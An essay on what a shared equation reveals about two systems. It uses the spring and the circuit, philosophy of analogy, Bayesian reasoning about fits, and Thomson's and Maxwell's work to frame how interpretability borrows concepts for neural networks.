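# What a shared mathematical model shows about shared nature, in science and in the study of neural networks

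## What does it mean for two systems to share a mathematical model?

A mathematical model is a set of equations or other formal rules that people use to describe, predict or explain some part of the world. The same equations often describe things that have little else in common. Physicists use one equation for both a weight on a spring and the charge in an electric circuit, researchers turned a model of magnets into a model of memory, and they have fitted the same model of decision-making to people and fruit flies. People have long asked what such a match shows about the things themselves, and the answer depends on the case. The match between light and electromagnetic waves was a clue that they are the same thing, but nobody concludes this about the spring and the circuit. The question now arises again for artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, because researchers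 describe what happens inside them with equations and concepts from the study of brains and minds.

The spring and the circuit are a good first example because the facts about them are undisputed and we can see exactly which conclusions about one also hold for the other.

### A spring and a circuit

Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. A damper, such as a piston in oil, resists the motion with a force proportional to the speed; call its strength c. Write x for the distance of the weight from its resting place, x″ for its acceleration and x′ for its velocity. Newton's law of motion then gives

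m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0.

Now take a coil, a resistor and a capacitor in a closed loop. The coil has an inductance L, which means that it takes a voltage to change the current through it. The resistor has a resistance R. The capacitor, a pair of metal plates, holds a charge q, and the voltage across it is q divided by its capacitance C. The voltages around the loop add up to zero:

L q″ + R q′ + q/C = 0.

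Let m be 1 kilogram, c 0.2 newton-seconds per metre and k 4 newtons per metre. Let L be 1 henry, R 0.2 ohms and C 0.25 farads. Since 1/0.25 is 4, both equations turn into

y″ + 0.2 y′ + 4 y = 0,

with y for either the distance or the charge. The solution is a wave that dies away, y = A e^(−0.1t) cos(ωt + φ), where ω = √(4 − 0.1²), or about 2 radians per second, and A and φ depend on how the motion starts. One full swing takes about 3.1 seconds. The factor e^(−0.1t) gives a time constant of 10 seconds, the time in which the swings shrink to 37% of their size. Pull the weight 10 centimetres aside and let go, and ten seconds later it swings about 3.7 centimetres either way. Put 0.1 coulombs on the capacitor, and ten seconds later the charge peaks at about 0.037 coulombs.

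| Spring | Circuit |
|---|---|
| mass m | inductance L |
| damping c | resistance R |
| stiffness k | inverse capacitance 1/C |
| displacement x | charge q |
| velocity x′ | current q′ |
| applied force F | applied voltage V |

The first four pairs come from *Analogies Between an m-c-k Mechanical System and an LRC Electrical Circuit*, a LibreTexts engineering text, and the other two from *Linear Systems and Review*, a chapter of The Feynman Lectures on Physics.

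Any result that follows from the equation alone holds for both the circuit and the weight on the spring. Doubling the resistance shortens the time constant of the charge's decay from 10 seconds to 5, so doubling the strength of the damper will do the same for the weight's motion. At 4 ohms the charge drains away without oscillating, so a damper of 4 newton-seconds per metre will stop the weight from oscillating. We can know this without testing the spring, provided that the equation really describes it.

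Engineers have used shared models to test designs. The Feynman Lectures on Physics describe how to find out how much a new car will shake on a bumpy road without building the car. An engineer builds a circuit in which coils represent the inertia of the wheels, capacitors represent the springs, and resistors represent the shock absorbers. A varying voltage represents the road, and the charge on one capacitor shows how the left wheel jiggles. If the wheel jiggles too much, the engineer turns a dial to try another shock absorber. Such a circuit, called an analog computer, is useful because a resistor is easier to change than a shock absorber.

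Other conclusions do not carry over at all. A mass of 1 kilogram weighs about 9.8 newtons on Earth, but an inductance of 1 henry implies nothing about how heavy the coil is. The current in the coil produces a magnetic field, and from this it does not follow that a moving weight produces one. Neither property has a term in the equation. (Gravity only shifts the resting place of a hanging weight and then drops out.)

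A less obvious limit is that the equation holds for each system only within a range, and the two ranges differ. A spring breaks if pulled hard enough, and long before that its force stops being proportional to the stretch. If the weight rubs on a table instead of pushing oil around, the friction is roughly constant at any speed, which gives a different equation. The Feynman chapter notes that friction proportional to speed is hard to arrange in mechanics, whereas the corresponding electrical law is extremely accurate for most metals. The equation is therefore nearly exact for the circuit and rougher for the mechanical system, and a prediction about the car can be no better than the assumption that its shock absorbers behave like resistors.

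### Structure, construal, template, reification

A model's *target* is the real system that people use it to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* defines a target as a selected part or aspect of the world. In the example, the target is the weight's motion, not its colour or price.

The equation in y above is what philosophers of science call a *model structure*, the mathematics of a model without any statement of what its symbols stand for. To get a model of the spring, we have to add a *construal*, in this case that y is a distance in metres and 4 is a stiffness. *The math is not the territory* (Andrews, 2021) illustrates the distinction with the Lotka–Volterra equations. Alfred Lotka proposed them in 1910 for the rise and fall of chemical concentrations. In 1926 Vito Volterra used formally equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic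 had multiplied during the First World War, when fishing almost stopped. The two models have the same structure but different construals, because the variables stand for concentrations of chemicals in Lotka's model and densities of fish in Volterra's.

If this division is right, a bare structure, such as the equation in y, is neither true nor false until someone says what y stands for. Andrews draws this conclusion about the free energy principle, a mathematical framework for brains and organisms whose interpretation is disputed.

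In *Magnetized Memories*, Knuuttila and Loettgers use the term *model template* for a mathematical structure or method of computation that scientists reuse, together with a general idea of what it describes. The template in the example is the equation in y plus the idea of something that leaves its balance point, meets a push back, overshoots and loses energy on the way. They take the word "template" from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who stressed that scientists reuse the forms they are able to compute with. The Feynman chapter gives a similar reason for the importance of linear equations, which include the spring's: "we can solve them". But the reason it calls the most important is that the fundamental laws of physics are often linear too. Knuuttila and Loettgers do not think that ease of computation can fully explain the reuse, because scientists need the general idea to see that a template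 might apply to a new system. Ease of computation probably explains the reuse in some cases and the general idea explains it in others, and how much weight a match deserves as evidence depends on which explanation is right about the case at hand.

*Reification*, finally, is the mistake of taking a feature of a model for a feature of its target. In the spring model, the factor e^(−0.1t) never reaches zero, so the weight swings for ever, in ever smaller swings. A real weight comes to rest, so it would be reification to conclude from the model that springs never stop. Andrews includes a less obvious form, in which someone carries parts of the old construal over when applying the structure to a new field. For example, engineers say that a coil has "electrical inertia", which is harmless unless someone infers that a coil with more of it is heavier.

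### Hesse, Bartha and Norton on analogy

The usual vocabulary for comparing two systems comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse, whose 1966 account is a main subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Hesse wrote an analogy as a table with a column for each system. *Horizontal* relations are the similarities and differences between the columns. *Vertical* relations hold among the properties within one column, and Hesse required them to be causal. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they go round the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis. These similarities are all horizontal, and they leave open the vertical question of whether the Earth's turning on its axis has anything to do with there being life on it.

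Hesse also sorted the entries in the table, using terms from John Maynard Keynes. The known similarities are the *positive analogy* and the known differences are the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of the known features of one system for which nobody has yet found or ruled out a counterpart in the other. For the spring and the circuit, the damped wave belongs to the positive analogy, and weight and magnetic field belong to the negative. An analogy is useful in its neutral part, which is where an engineer is working after testing the circuit but before building the car.

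A *formal analogy* is a match in the relations among parts or quantities, whatever the parts are. Stiffness and mass determine the spring's frequency in the same way that capacitance and inductance determine the circuit's. In a *material analogy*, the two systems have properties in common. Hesse meant similarities that people notice before they have any theory, as when they noticed that sound echoes and light reflects. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, instead defines analogy itself by sameness of relations, whether or not the related elements resemble each other.

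Hesse held that a good argument from analogy needs a material analogy, meaning noticeable similarities between the two systems. It also needs causal relations in the system one argues from and no known essential difference between the two. The demand for noticeable similarity seems too strict, because a coil and a capacitor look nothing like a weight on a spring, yet the inferences above are about as safe as inferences get. But the analogy is not purely formal either, because the two systems share a physical property that no one could spot by looking. The stretched spring starts with energy ½kx², which is 0.02 joules, and the charged capacitor starts with q²/2C, which is also 0.02 joules. This energy is the same physical quantity in both systems, and in both it ends up as heat.

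Fraser (2022), in *Justifying the use of purely formal analogies in physics*, argues that an analogy can be useful even when it rests on no shared physical property. In 1974 Kenneth Wilson and John Kogut took a method from the theory of magnets close to the temperature at which they magnetise spontaneously, and used it to construct a model in particle physics. On Fraser's reading, a mathematical problem linked the two fields, since both had infinitely many variables and the quantities that physicists wanted to calculate came out infinite. According to Fraser, such reasoning shows that the new model and the procedure for constructing it deserve to be taken seriously, but it does not confirm the model, much less show that particles are like magnets.

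Paul Bartha disagrees with Fraser about purely formal cases, but his two general requirements are useful outside that dispute. First, in the system one argues from, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the further feature one wants to infer. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which rules out any critical difference. An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows why it is not enough for the relations to be the same. "Has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour flock together, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so, because the logic of "same colour" has no connection with flocking. With the spring, the connection is the derivation of the damped wave from the equation, and it shows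 which differences are critical. The colour of the coil plays no part in the derivation, but L must be constant, so the inference can fail for a coil with an iron core, whose inductance changes when the current is large.

John Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, thinks that the search for general requirements is a mistake. He thinks an analogy is warranted by a particular fact about the two systems, a "fact of analogy", and never by the form of the argument. His best example is Galileo, who compared points of light and dark shapes on the moon with sunlight and shadow among mountains on Earth, and concluded that the moon has mountains. The moon's dark depressions also resemble seas, but an argument of the same form would lead to the false conclusion that the moon has seas. The two inferences differ only in the facts behind them. Light casts shadows on the moon as it does on Earth, but the moon has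 no water to fill a sea.

Norton's view suits the spring and the circuit very well. Every part of each responds in fixed proportion, which one can establish by measurement. The circuit's behaviour then follows by calculation, and the spring is only a convenient way of talking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this view gives little help in the cases where people most want it, when the fact the systems share is itself what they are trying to infer. That seems fair, since someone who wonders whether two poorly understood systems work alike cannot start from the fact that they do.

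### Same behaviour, same mechanism, same kind

When people say that two systems "work alike", their claims can differ greatly in strength. Much confusion comes from drawing a strong conclusion from evidence that supports only a weak one.

The weakest claim, the *same-behaviour claim*, is that certain measured quantities vary in the same way in two systems. For example, the displacement of the weight and the charge on the capacitor follow the same damped wave. One can check this by measuring both and laying one curve over the other. The claim is true of the spring and the circuit as long as their parts respond linearly, and it covers only the quantities measured.

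The *same-mechanism claim* adds that corresponding parts, interacting in corresponding ways, produce that behaviour in both systems. Two matching curves cannot establish this. Suppose a computer holds a recording of the weight's positions and moves a dot on a screen accordingly. The dot and the weight move alike, but if someone pushes the weight in mid-swing, the dot carries on as before. The circuit is a closer match, because a jolt of voltage disturbs the charge just as a push disturbs the weight, and each part has a counterpart with the same job. The spring and the capacitor store energy away from the balance point, the moving weight and the coil carry the system past it, and the damper and the resistor turn energy into heat.

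At that level of description, the same-mechanism claim is true. One level down it is false, because the spring pulls back through forces between atoms in a metal and the capacitor through the attraction of separated charges. Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to say at what level of detail the parts are supposed to correspond. The correspondence also depends on how the components are connected. If the same three components are connected in parallel instead of in series, the voltage v across them obeys C v″ + v′/R + v/L = 0. The coil, which corresponded to the weight in the series circuit, now corresponds to the spring, and the capacitor corresponds to the weight.

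The strongest claim is the *same-kind claim*, that two systems are instances of one thing. Whether it is true of the spring and the circuit depends on the sort of kind. Both are damped oscillators, and "damped oscillator" is a *functional kind*, which people define by what its members do or how they are organised, not by their material. In that sense the claim is true, but it adds little to the same-mechanism claim. Members of a functional kind need share only the properties in its definition and whatever follows from them. These don't include the weight and the magnetic field in the earlier example, which is how one can tell that the circuit is not literally a kind of spring. The claim that light is an electromagnetic wave, by contrast, is an identity, so light has every property of electromagnetic waves of the right wavelength, including properties that nobody had in mind when they made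 the comparison.

In practice, too, scientists can establish that two systems share a mathematical law without establishing that they share a physical nature. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow sphere of uniform density. He inferred that electrical force probably weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does. Fraser, following Bartha, holds that this was a good argument at the time partly because of the prospect of a single theory in which the two forces would be of the same physical kind. Priestley's law proved correct, but physicists still have no accepted theory that makes gravity and electricity one force.

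### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum to produce one number. The units are arranged in *layers*, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. *Training* sets the weights. Over many examples, a procedure measures how far the network's output is from the desired one and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. While the network processes an input, its activity at any layer is a list of numbers, one for each unit. Today's language models use a design called the *transformer*, which keeps such a list for every piece of the text and repeatedly mixes in information from the lists for other pieces, in proportions that it computes from the text.

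People knew what a distance and a push were before anyone wrote the equation for the spring, so the construal came first. A neural network's engineers instead start with the entire structure, including every weight, but they have no construal for most of what happens between the input and the output. *Interpretability*, the study of what a network's internal parts and activity represent and do, is the attempt to supply one, and many of its terms were first used to describe brains and minds.

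## How much does a shared equation prove by itself?

Engineers know what every part of a spring and a circuit does before they compare their equations. People know far less about the parts of a brain, an economy or a trained neural network, so an equation that fits may be their best evidence about the mechanism. That evidence is weaker the more often the same equation would also fit systems with quite different mechanisms.

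In *General System Theory*, the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1968) concluded from recurring equations that there are laws of systems in general, where a system is any set of interacting elements. The equation for exponential growth describes bacterial cells, populations of animals and people, and the number of publications in genetics. The equations for competing species also appear in physical chemistry and economics. Researchers had often arrived at the same law independently, unaware that another field already had it. Bertalanffy proposed a new science to work out the general laws, which would be useful even to someone who didn't know the mechanism. For example, a physiologist who recognises a feedback loop can describe how it regulates the body without knowing its inner workings.

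Von Bertalanffy wrote that his examples of exponential growth, such as bacteria and publications, have completely different causal mechanisms. He held that they obey the same law because they all belong to one functional kind, "system".

The philosopher R. C. Buck attacked this approach in a chapter of a 1956 volume. Its editors, Feigl and Scriven, credit the chapter with pointing out "profound logical difficulties". Buck argued that nobody can think of anything, or any combination of things, that would not count as a system. If so, calling something a system says nothing about it. In his book, von Bertalanffy answers this kind of objection by saying that one can define narrower classes of system by their differential equations and then derive a great deal about each class. That is true, but the results then follow from the equations, and calling bacteria and publications "systems" does not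 help explain why they obey the same one.

He also compared his laws with the law of gravitation, which covers apples, planets and tides although these have little else in common. But the same force acts on apples, planets and the sea, while nothing comparable acts on both bacteria and publications. One equation might fit both for more ordinary reasons.

### Near a minimum, almost everything is a spring

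Draw the potential energy U of some object as a curve over its position x, and let the object rest at x₀, where the curve is lowest. If the curve is smooth, its height near x₀ is a sum of powers of the distance d = x − x₀:

U = U(x₀) + U′(x₀) d + ½ U″(x₀) d² + ⅙ U‴(x₀) d³ + …

The first term is a constant and contributes no force. The second is zero, because a smooth curve is level at its lowest point. When d is small, d³ and the higher powers are much smaller than d². This leaves ½kd², the energy of a spring of stiffness k = U″(x₀). With friction proportional to speed, the object follows the same equation as the weight on the spring.

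This argument applies equally to a pendulum, a cork bobbing in a pond and the two atoms of an oxygen molecule, because it doesn't depend on what the object is. The exceptions are curves with a sharp corner at the bottom and curves so flat there that U″ is zero, such as U = d⁴. So if small disturbances in two systems both produce damped waves, each system probably has a smooth minimum and some friction, but we have learned hardly anything about what either is made of or how it works.

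The terms that the small-angle approximation drops are more informative. A pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side takes about 0.2% longer per swing than one that barely moves, and few people would notice. At 90 degrees it takes 18% longer. An ideal spring takes the same time however far one pulls it, so the difference between the two systems becomes clear only when the swings are large.

Exponential growth has a similar explanation. Suppose the growth rate of a bacterial population depends smoothly on its size N and is zero when N is zero, because bacteria come only from bacteria. The growth rate is then aN + bN² + …, and while N is small the first term dominates, which makes the growth exponential. If we also keep the second term and b is negative, growth levels off in an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, which arises nearly as easily. Von Bertalanffy knew the objection that the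 exponential law recurs only because it is so simple. He replied that his theory was meant mainly for harder problems, in which a large but limited number of elements interact. That is a reason to pursue those problems, but the exponential law remains weak evidence for general principles of systems.

### Two mechanisms for one accident record

Even an equation that fits only some systems may have more than one mechanism behind it. In a hypothetical factory with 1,000 workers, 500 have no accidents in a year, 250 have one, 125 have two, about 63 have three, and so on, halving each time. The average is one accident per worker. If all the workers had the same constant risk, we would expect about 368 to have no accidents, 368 to have one, 184 to have two and 61 to have three. The actual record has more workers with no accidents and more with many. It follows a *negative binomial distribution*,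 a standard formula for counts that are more spread out than equal risks would make them.

One possible mechanism is that the workers differ from the start, and that each worker's risk stays fixed. A worker who averages λ accidents a year has exactly n of them with probability e^(−λ) λⁿ/n!. Let the workforce contain many people with a low λ and few with a high one, with density e^(−λ). The share of all workers who have n accidents is then

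∫₀^∞ e^(−λ) (λⁿ/n!) e^(−λ) dλ = (½)^(n+1),

or a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, as in the record.

The other mechanism is contagion: each accident raises the risk of the next, perhaps because an injured worker is slower or more nervous. If everyone starts with a risk of 0.693 accidents a year (the natural logarithm of 2), and every accident adds another 0.693, the chance of no accident in the first year is e^(−0.693), which is a half. Each worker with n − 1 accidents moves into the group with n at a rate of 0.693n a year, and each worker with n accidents leaves that group at a rate of 0.693(n + 1). Solving the equations for these rates in order from n = 0 shows that the share of workers with n accidents after t years is e^(−0.693t) (1 − e^(−0.693t))ⁿ. At the end of the first year this is again (½)^(n+1).

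The yearly table therefore can't show whether risks are fixed or accidents are contagious, even with a million workers. The difference matters to the factory, because it makes sense to move accident-prone workers away from the dangerous machines if risks are fixed, but more sense to look after workers following their first accident if accidents are contagious.

It is tempting to check whether workers who had accidents in the first year have more in the second. They do on both models, since past accidents are a sign of high risk on one and a cause of it on the other. Other data are more helpful:

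| Observation | Fixed risks | Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| workers with 0, 1 and 2 accidents in year one | 500, 250, 125 | 500, 250, 125 |
| average in year two for a worker with n accidents in year one | (n + 1)/2 | n + 1 |
| of the 250 workers with one accident, number who had it in the second half of year one | 125 | about 146 |
| total accidents in year two | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The third row differs because, under contagion, a worker hurt in January is at higher risk for the rest of the year, and so is more likely to have a second accident and leave the one-accident group. Dates and yearly totals would be enough to distinguish these two models if nothing else changed, but a busy autumn would also push accidents into the second half of the year.

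Even perfect records cannot distinguish fixed risks from a slightly different contagion model. In this model, risk rises with every accident but falls with time on the job, so that after t years and n accidents a worker's risk is (n + 1)/(t + 1) per year. Every possible sequence of accident dates then has exactly the same probability as under fixed risks. Telling the two apart requires an experiment. The factory could completely protect a randomly chosen half of the workers for the first year, then remove the protection. If risks are fixed, both halves will then have accidents at the same rate. Under either version of contagion, the protected workers will start the second year at half the rate of the others, because they have had no accidents. This assumes that a year of protection does not make people careless. Biologists have had the same trouble with power laws in animal movement and brain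 activity, since several mechanisms can produce a power law.

### A small stock of equations

A shared equation can come from the scientists as well as from the systems, because scientists choose which equations to try and their choices overlap. Knuuttila and Loettgers quote Paul Humphreys, who says the quantitative sciences rely heavily on a "relatively small number of computational templates". Humphreys adds that science would be vastly more difficult if every phenomenon needed its own mathematics. If people in two fields take their equations from the same short list, they will often end up with the same one, even if their subjects have little in common.

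Scientists used to have very few equations they could solve. Von Bertalanffy reprints a 1967 classification of how hard equations are to solve with pen and paper. A single linear differential equation in one variable is "easy", several together are "difficult" and many are "essentially impossible". A single nonlinear one is already "very difficult", and several are "impossible". Von Bertalanffy says the systems that interest him generally need several nonlinear equations at once, but the laws he could point to in many fields, such as exponential growth, mostly came from the easy equations. Computers have made more equations usable, and Knuuttila and Loettgers note that digital computing made the Lotka–Volterra equations a suitable case for studying nonlinear dynamics. Computers also allow models that fit one target so closely that nobody would expect to find the same equations in another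 field, such as economics. Von Bertalanffy mentions one of glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar in cells, with more than 100 nonlinear equations for fourteen reaction steps.

Trying several equations makes a lucky fit more likely. If each of ten standard equations has an independent 10% chance of fitting some data passably by luck, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A reader who sees only the equation that worked will find the match more impressive than it is.

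Researchers' habits also limit which models they use. Herfeld's *Model Transfer in Science* surveys research on why models move between fields and reports that economists have been more open to imported models that can accommodate their idea of equilibrium. Many analytical sociologists insist on modelling people as rational choosers. When two such fields share a model, it may be because of what their researchers were willing to accept.

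Convenience also weakens von Bertalanffy's point about independent discovery, because researchers who have never met may have learned the same mathematics. Even so, some templates may well have spread because scientists saw a real likeness between systems, as Knuuttila and Loettgers think, but someone has to show that likeness for each new target.

As Herfeld explains, Humphreys holds that scientists are justified in using a template in a new field only if its *construction assumptions*, the assumptions from which it was derived, are true there. For example, the Barabási–Albert model of networks assumes that a network keeps growing and that new members prefer to connect to members who already have many connections. The number of connections per member then follows a power law, which means that a few members have enormously many. Finding a power law in a real network does not show that the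 network grew in this way, because other assumptions can lead to the same law. Scientists also have to check whether new members prefer to connect to well-connected ones.

On this view, a template's success in one field may inspire its use in another but does nothing to justify that use. Lin argues in *Knowledge Transfer, Templates, and the Spillovers* that the justification for a claim in one field sometimes does depend on a result that another field obtained with the same mathematics. Lin calls these cases "spillovers" and finds one in the history of the Chomsky hierarchy, a ranking of formal grammars that began in linguistics and spread to computer science and cognitive biology. Even there, the support comes from a particular result, not from the fact that several fields use the hierarchy.

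### Newman's objection to bare structure

A match is even easier to get if the person making the comparison can choose what counts as a relation. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised this problem against Bertrand Russell in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. We can know that unperceived events stand in some pattern of relations, but not what the events or the relations are like in themselves.

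Newman, following Russell, counts two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. In one of his examples, there are four people. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but A and C are strangers, and so are B and D. Four dots on a circle, with lines joining neighbours, have the same structure.

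Four coins on a table also have this structure if we are free to pick the relation. We can number the coins and pick a relation that holds only between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. We could just as easily pick one that links coin 1 to each of the others. Newman's general point is that any collection with enough members has any structure we like under some relation. So if we say that the world has a certain structure without specifying the relation, we say hardly more than how many things it contains.

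An obvious defence is to allow only "real" relations and exclude those that are just lists of pairs. Newman answers that once the objects have names, it is easy to find a relation that is more than a list and still gives the pattern. If one of four objects is named with a Roman letter and the others with Greek letters, then "has a name from a different alphabet" links the first to each of the rest. That relation is real but trivial. The defender now has to separate trivial relations from important ones, which is impossible if we know only which things a relation links. Newman concludes that we must know the relation independently. In Russell's case he suggests nearness in space and time, which we know from experience. But Russell can then no longer say that we know only structure.

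The objection doesn't fully apply to most scientific models, because researchers don't choose the relations freely. In the spring model, for example, they measure x with a ruler, whether or not the equation holds. But some freedom often remains because, as Knuuttila and Loettgers point out, any system can be described in several ways, which yield several structures. If a researcher decides which measurement stands for which variable only after seeing what makes the equation fit, part of the match is the researcher's own work. Researchers can guard against this by making that choice first, for reasons unrelated to the fit.

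### How far a match should move us

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly a shared equation supports the hypothesis that two systems share a mechanism. Suppose we give that hypothesis a 10% chance before looking at any equation. Among 1,000 such pairs of systems, we would expect 100 to share a mechanism and 900 not to.

Suppose first that the fit is loose, such as "both curves look like damped waves". Say it turns up with probability 0.9 if the mechanism is shared and 0.6 if it is not. The second probability is high because the approximations and choices described above so often produce a loose fit. Then 90 of the 100 pairs that share a mechanism fit, and so do 540 of the 900 that don't. Of the 630 pairs that fit, 90 share a mechanism, which is about 14%, only slightly more than the 10% among all pairs.

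Now take a precise prediction that comes true with probability 0.9 if the mechanism is shared and 0.01 if it is not. Again, 90 of the 100 pairs that share a mechanism pass, but only 9 of the 900 that don't. So about 91% of the pairs that pass (90 of 99) share a mechanism.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the fit is under both hypotheses, not just the one we favor. The ratio between the two probabilities is 1.5 for the loose fit and 90 for the precise one. For the yearly accident table, the ratio between contagion and fixed risks is exactly 1, so the table should not change anyone's mind. Suppose we also learned that 146 of the 250 single accidents fell in the second half of the year. That would be about 35 times as probable under contagion as under fixed risks, and would raise a 10% chance of contagion to about 79% if fixed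 risks were the only alternative. The prior matters too. If it is 1%, even the precise prediction, with its ratio of 90, raises the probability to only about 48%.

Loose fits are seldom independent, so several together are usually weaker evidence than their number suggests. Five independent loose fits would give a combined likelihood ratio of about 7.6 and raise a probability of 10% to 46%. But five damped waves near five resting points all follow from the same approximation, so the fifth adds almost no evidence to the first.

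A fit can only be precise if the model has few free parameters, the constants that one adjusts until the curve matches. A parabola has three and can pass through any three consecutive points, so matching them is no achievement. The damped wave has four: its starting size, timing, frequency and rate of decay. With all four free, it will match many wobbles that come to rest.

Measuring the constants independently removes most of that freedom. If we measure the weight on a scale and find the spring's stiffness by hanging a known load from it, the equation gives a period of about 3.1 seconds with nothing left to adjust. If all we knew beforehand was that the period lay between 1 and 10 seconds, a wrong theory's prediction would fall within 1% of the right value less than one time in a hundred. Similarly, James Clerk Maxwell's identification of light with electromagnetic waves was persuasive in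 large part because a speed calculated from electrical measurements agreed with the measured speed of light.

The remaining test is to intervene, as with the protected workers. Fitting a curve to undisturbed behaviour uses that behaviour to choose the constants, but what happens when a part changes can still test the equation. If doubling the damping halves the time constant in both systems, and stiffening the spring raises the frequency as much as the corresponding change to the capacitor does, then a recording of the motion or a lucky curve is no longer a plausible explanation for the match.

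Even then, as with the spring and the circuit, a shared mechanism becomes more likely only at the level of detail that the equation covers.

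## When did a shared equation in physics reveal a shared nature?

In 1842 William Thomson, a seventeen-year-old student who later became Lord Kelvin, showed how to turn problems about electric charge into problems about heat. Nobody concluded that charge is a kind of heat. Twenty years later James Clerk Maxwell calculated the speed of electromagnetic waves, found that it was close to the speed of light, and correctly concluded that light consists of such waves. Equations matched in both cases, so something else must have justified Maxwell's conclusion.

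### Heat and electric charge

Thomson's *Reprint of Papers on Electrostatics and Magnetism* contains the 1842 article. It considers a small source that gives off heat at a constant rate inside an endless uniform solid. Once the temperatures have settled, the same amount of heat crosses every sphere around the source each second. A sphere of radius r has an area of 4πr², so the flow through each square metre falls as 1/r². Heat flows in proportion to how steeply the temperature drops, which gives

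dv/dr = −A/r², and therefore v = A/r,

where v is the temperature above that of the distant parts of the solid and A depends on the strength of the source. If v is 12 degrees at a distance of 1 metre, it is 6 degrees at 2 metres and 4 degrees at 3 metres.

The electric potential around a small charge, which is the energy that a unit of charge has at each point, also falls as 1/r, and the electric force falls as 1/r². With many sources or many charges, one adds up their contributions. Away from the sources and charges, both temperature and potential obey Laplace's equation,

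∂²v/∂x² + ∂²v/∂y² + ∂²v/∂z² = 0,

which means that v at any point is the average of its values on a small sphere around that point.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Thomson, Sir William (Baron Kelvin of Largs)*, Thomson was only looking for a way to solve heat problems with the theory of electricity, but the theory of heat also helped with electrical problems. If a closed surface around some heat sources has the same temperature everywhere, the temperature outside depends only on the surface's shape and temperature. We could therefore replace the sources with others spread over the surface that keep it at that temperature, and nothing outside would change. Likewise, a suitable layer of charge on a surface around a charged body can replace the body without changing the force outside. Thomson took more than a year to prove this by direct integration, then found that George Green had already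 proved it. He remarked that such theorems look like axioms to someone who thinks of them in terms of heat.

In *On Faraday's Lines of Force*, presented in 1855 and 1856, Maxwell called such a match a physical analogy, meaning a "partial similarity between the laws of one science and those of another" that makes each illustrate the other. He wanted a clear physical picture to think with, without having to believe a physical theory. He added that we could not distinguish heat from attraction by the formulas alone, but that the two look very different once we consider other facts.

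Steady heat flow and electrostatics both obey Laplace's equation, but they differ physically. A source of heat needs a constant supply of energy, while a charge on a well-insulated body stays there without one. Two charges push or pull each other, unlike two warm spots. When a source of heat starts up, its warmth takes about four times as long to reach twice the distance, whereas an electrical disturbance in empty space takes only twice as long. Laplace's equation doesn't capture this last difference because it describes only the settled state. The shared equation also has an ordinary explanation, like the one the previous section gave for springs. Anything that flows out evenly in three dimensions, without loss, thins out as 1/r². Maxwell used an imaginary incompressible fluid as a third example.

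One of the differences Maxwell gave turned out to be wrong. He contrasted heat, which passes between neighbouring parts of a material, with attraction, which was supposed to act directly between distant bodies. By 1865 he was arguing that electric and magnetic forces also work through the space between the bodies. The analogy with heat had suggested this better view, but the equation fits both views equally well, so he couldn't have used it to determine which was right.

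### Maxwell's number for light

In the same work, Maxwell was just as cautious about light. He recalled that people had long explained the bending of light in glass by treating light as particles that strong forces deflect at the surface. This analogy gives the right direction for the bent light but the wrong speed, because it requires light to travel faster in glass than in air, when it actually travels slower. The analogy with waves in an elastic material extends much further, but Maxwell warned that even this analogy rested "only on a resemblance in form".

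Maxwell gave up that caution in 1862. As Longair (2015) explains in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*, he had by then built a mechanical model of the medium that physicists believed filled all space. Rotating vortices represented magnetism, and small idle wheels between them represented particles of electricity. Since the medium was elastic, a disturbance would travel through it as a wave, and Maxwell could calculate the wave's speed from electrical measurements. The result agreed so well with the speed of light that, he wrote, "we can scarcely avoid the inference" that light is a wave in the same medium.

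The calculation uses two definitions of a unit of charge, one based on the force between charges at rest and the other on the force between electric currents. The ratio of the second unit to the first is a speed. Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had measured it by charging a capacitor, which gave them the charge in the first unit, and then discharging it through a galvanometer, which gave them the same charge in the second. In modern notation the speed is 1/√(ε₀μ₀), where ε₀ comes from the force between charges and μ₀ from the force between currents. With ε₀ = 8.854 × 10⁻¹² and μ₀ = 1.257 × 10⁻⁶ in SI units, it is about 3.00 × 10⁸ metres per second.

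Maxwell compared the electrical figure with three measurements of light in *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865):

| What was measured | Metres per second |
|---|---|
| ratio of the two units of charge (Weber and Kohlrausch) | 310,740,000 |
| light in air (Fizeau) | 314,858,000 |
| light in air (Foucault) | 298,000,000 |
| light in space (from the apparent shift of the stars as the Earth moves) | 308,000,000 |

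The electrical figure is 1.3% below Fizeau's and 4.3% above Foucault's, which Maxwell considered more accurate. The true value is about 299,792,000 metres per second, so both the electrical figure and Fizeau's were too high, and their close agreement was partly luck. But it was still remarkable that the electrical figure came within 4% of the true value, because nothing known about charges and currents alone ruled out a number a thousand times larger or smaller. The measurements were also independent. Maxwell wrote of the electrical one that "the only use made of light in the experiment was to see the instruments", and Foucault had used no electricity or magnetism to measure the speed of light.

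A match in form alone would have been much weaker evidence, because sound, tremors in rock and waves on a string all obey a wave equation. The form of the equation doesn't determine the speed, which differs among these waves. In the elastic theory of light, the speed depended on the stiffness and density of a medium, which nobody could measure directly, so physicists had to choose values that gave the right speed. Maxwell's theory had no such adjustable values, so the speed it gave was a precise prediction in the sense of the previous section.

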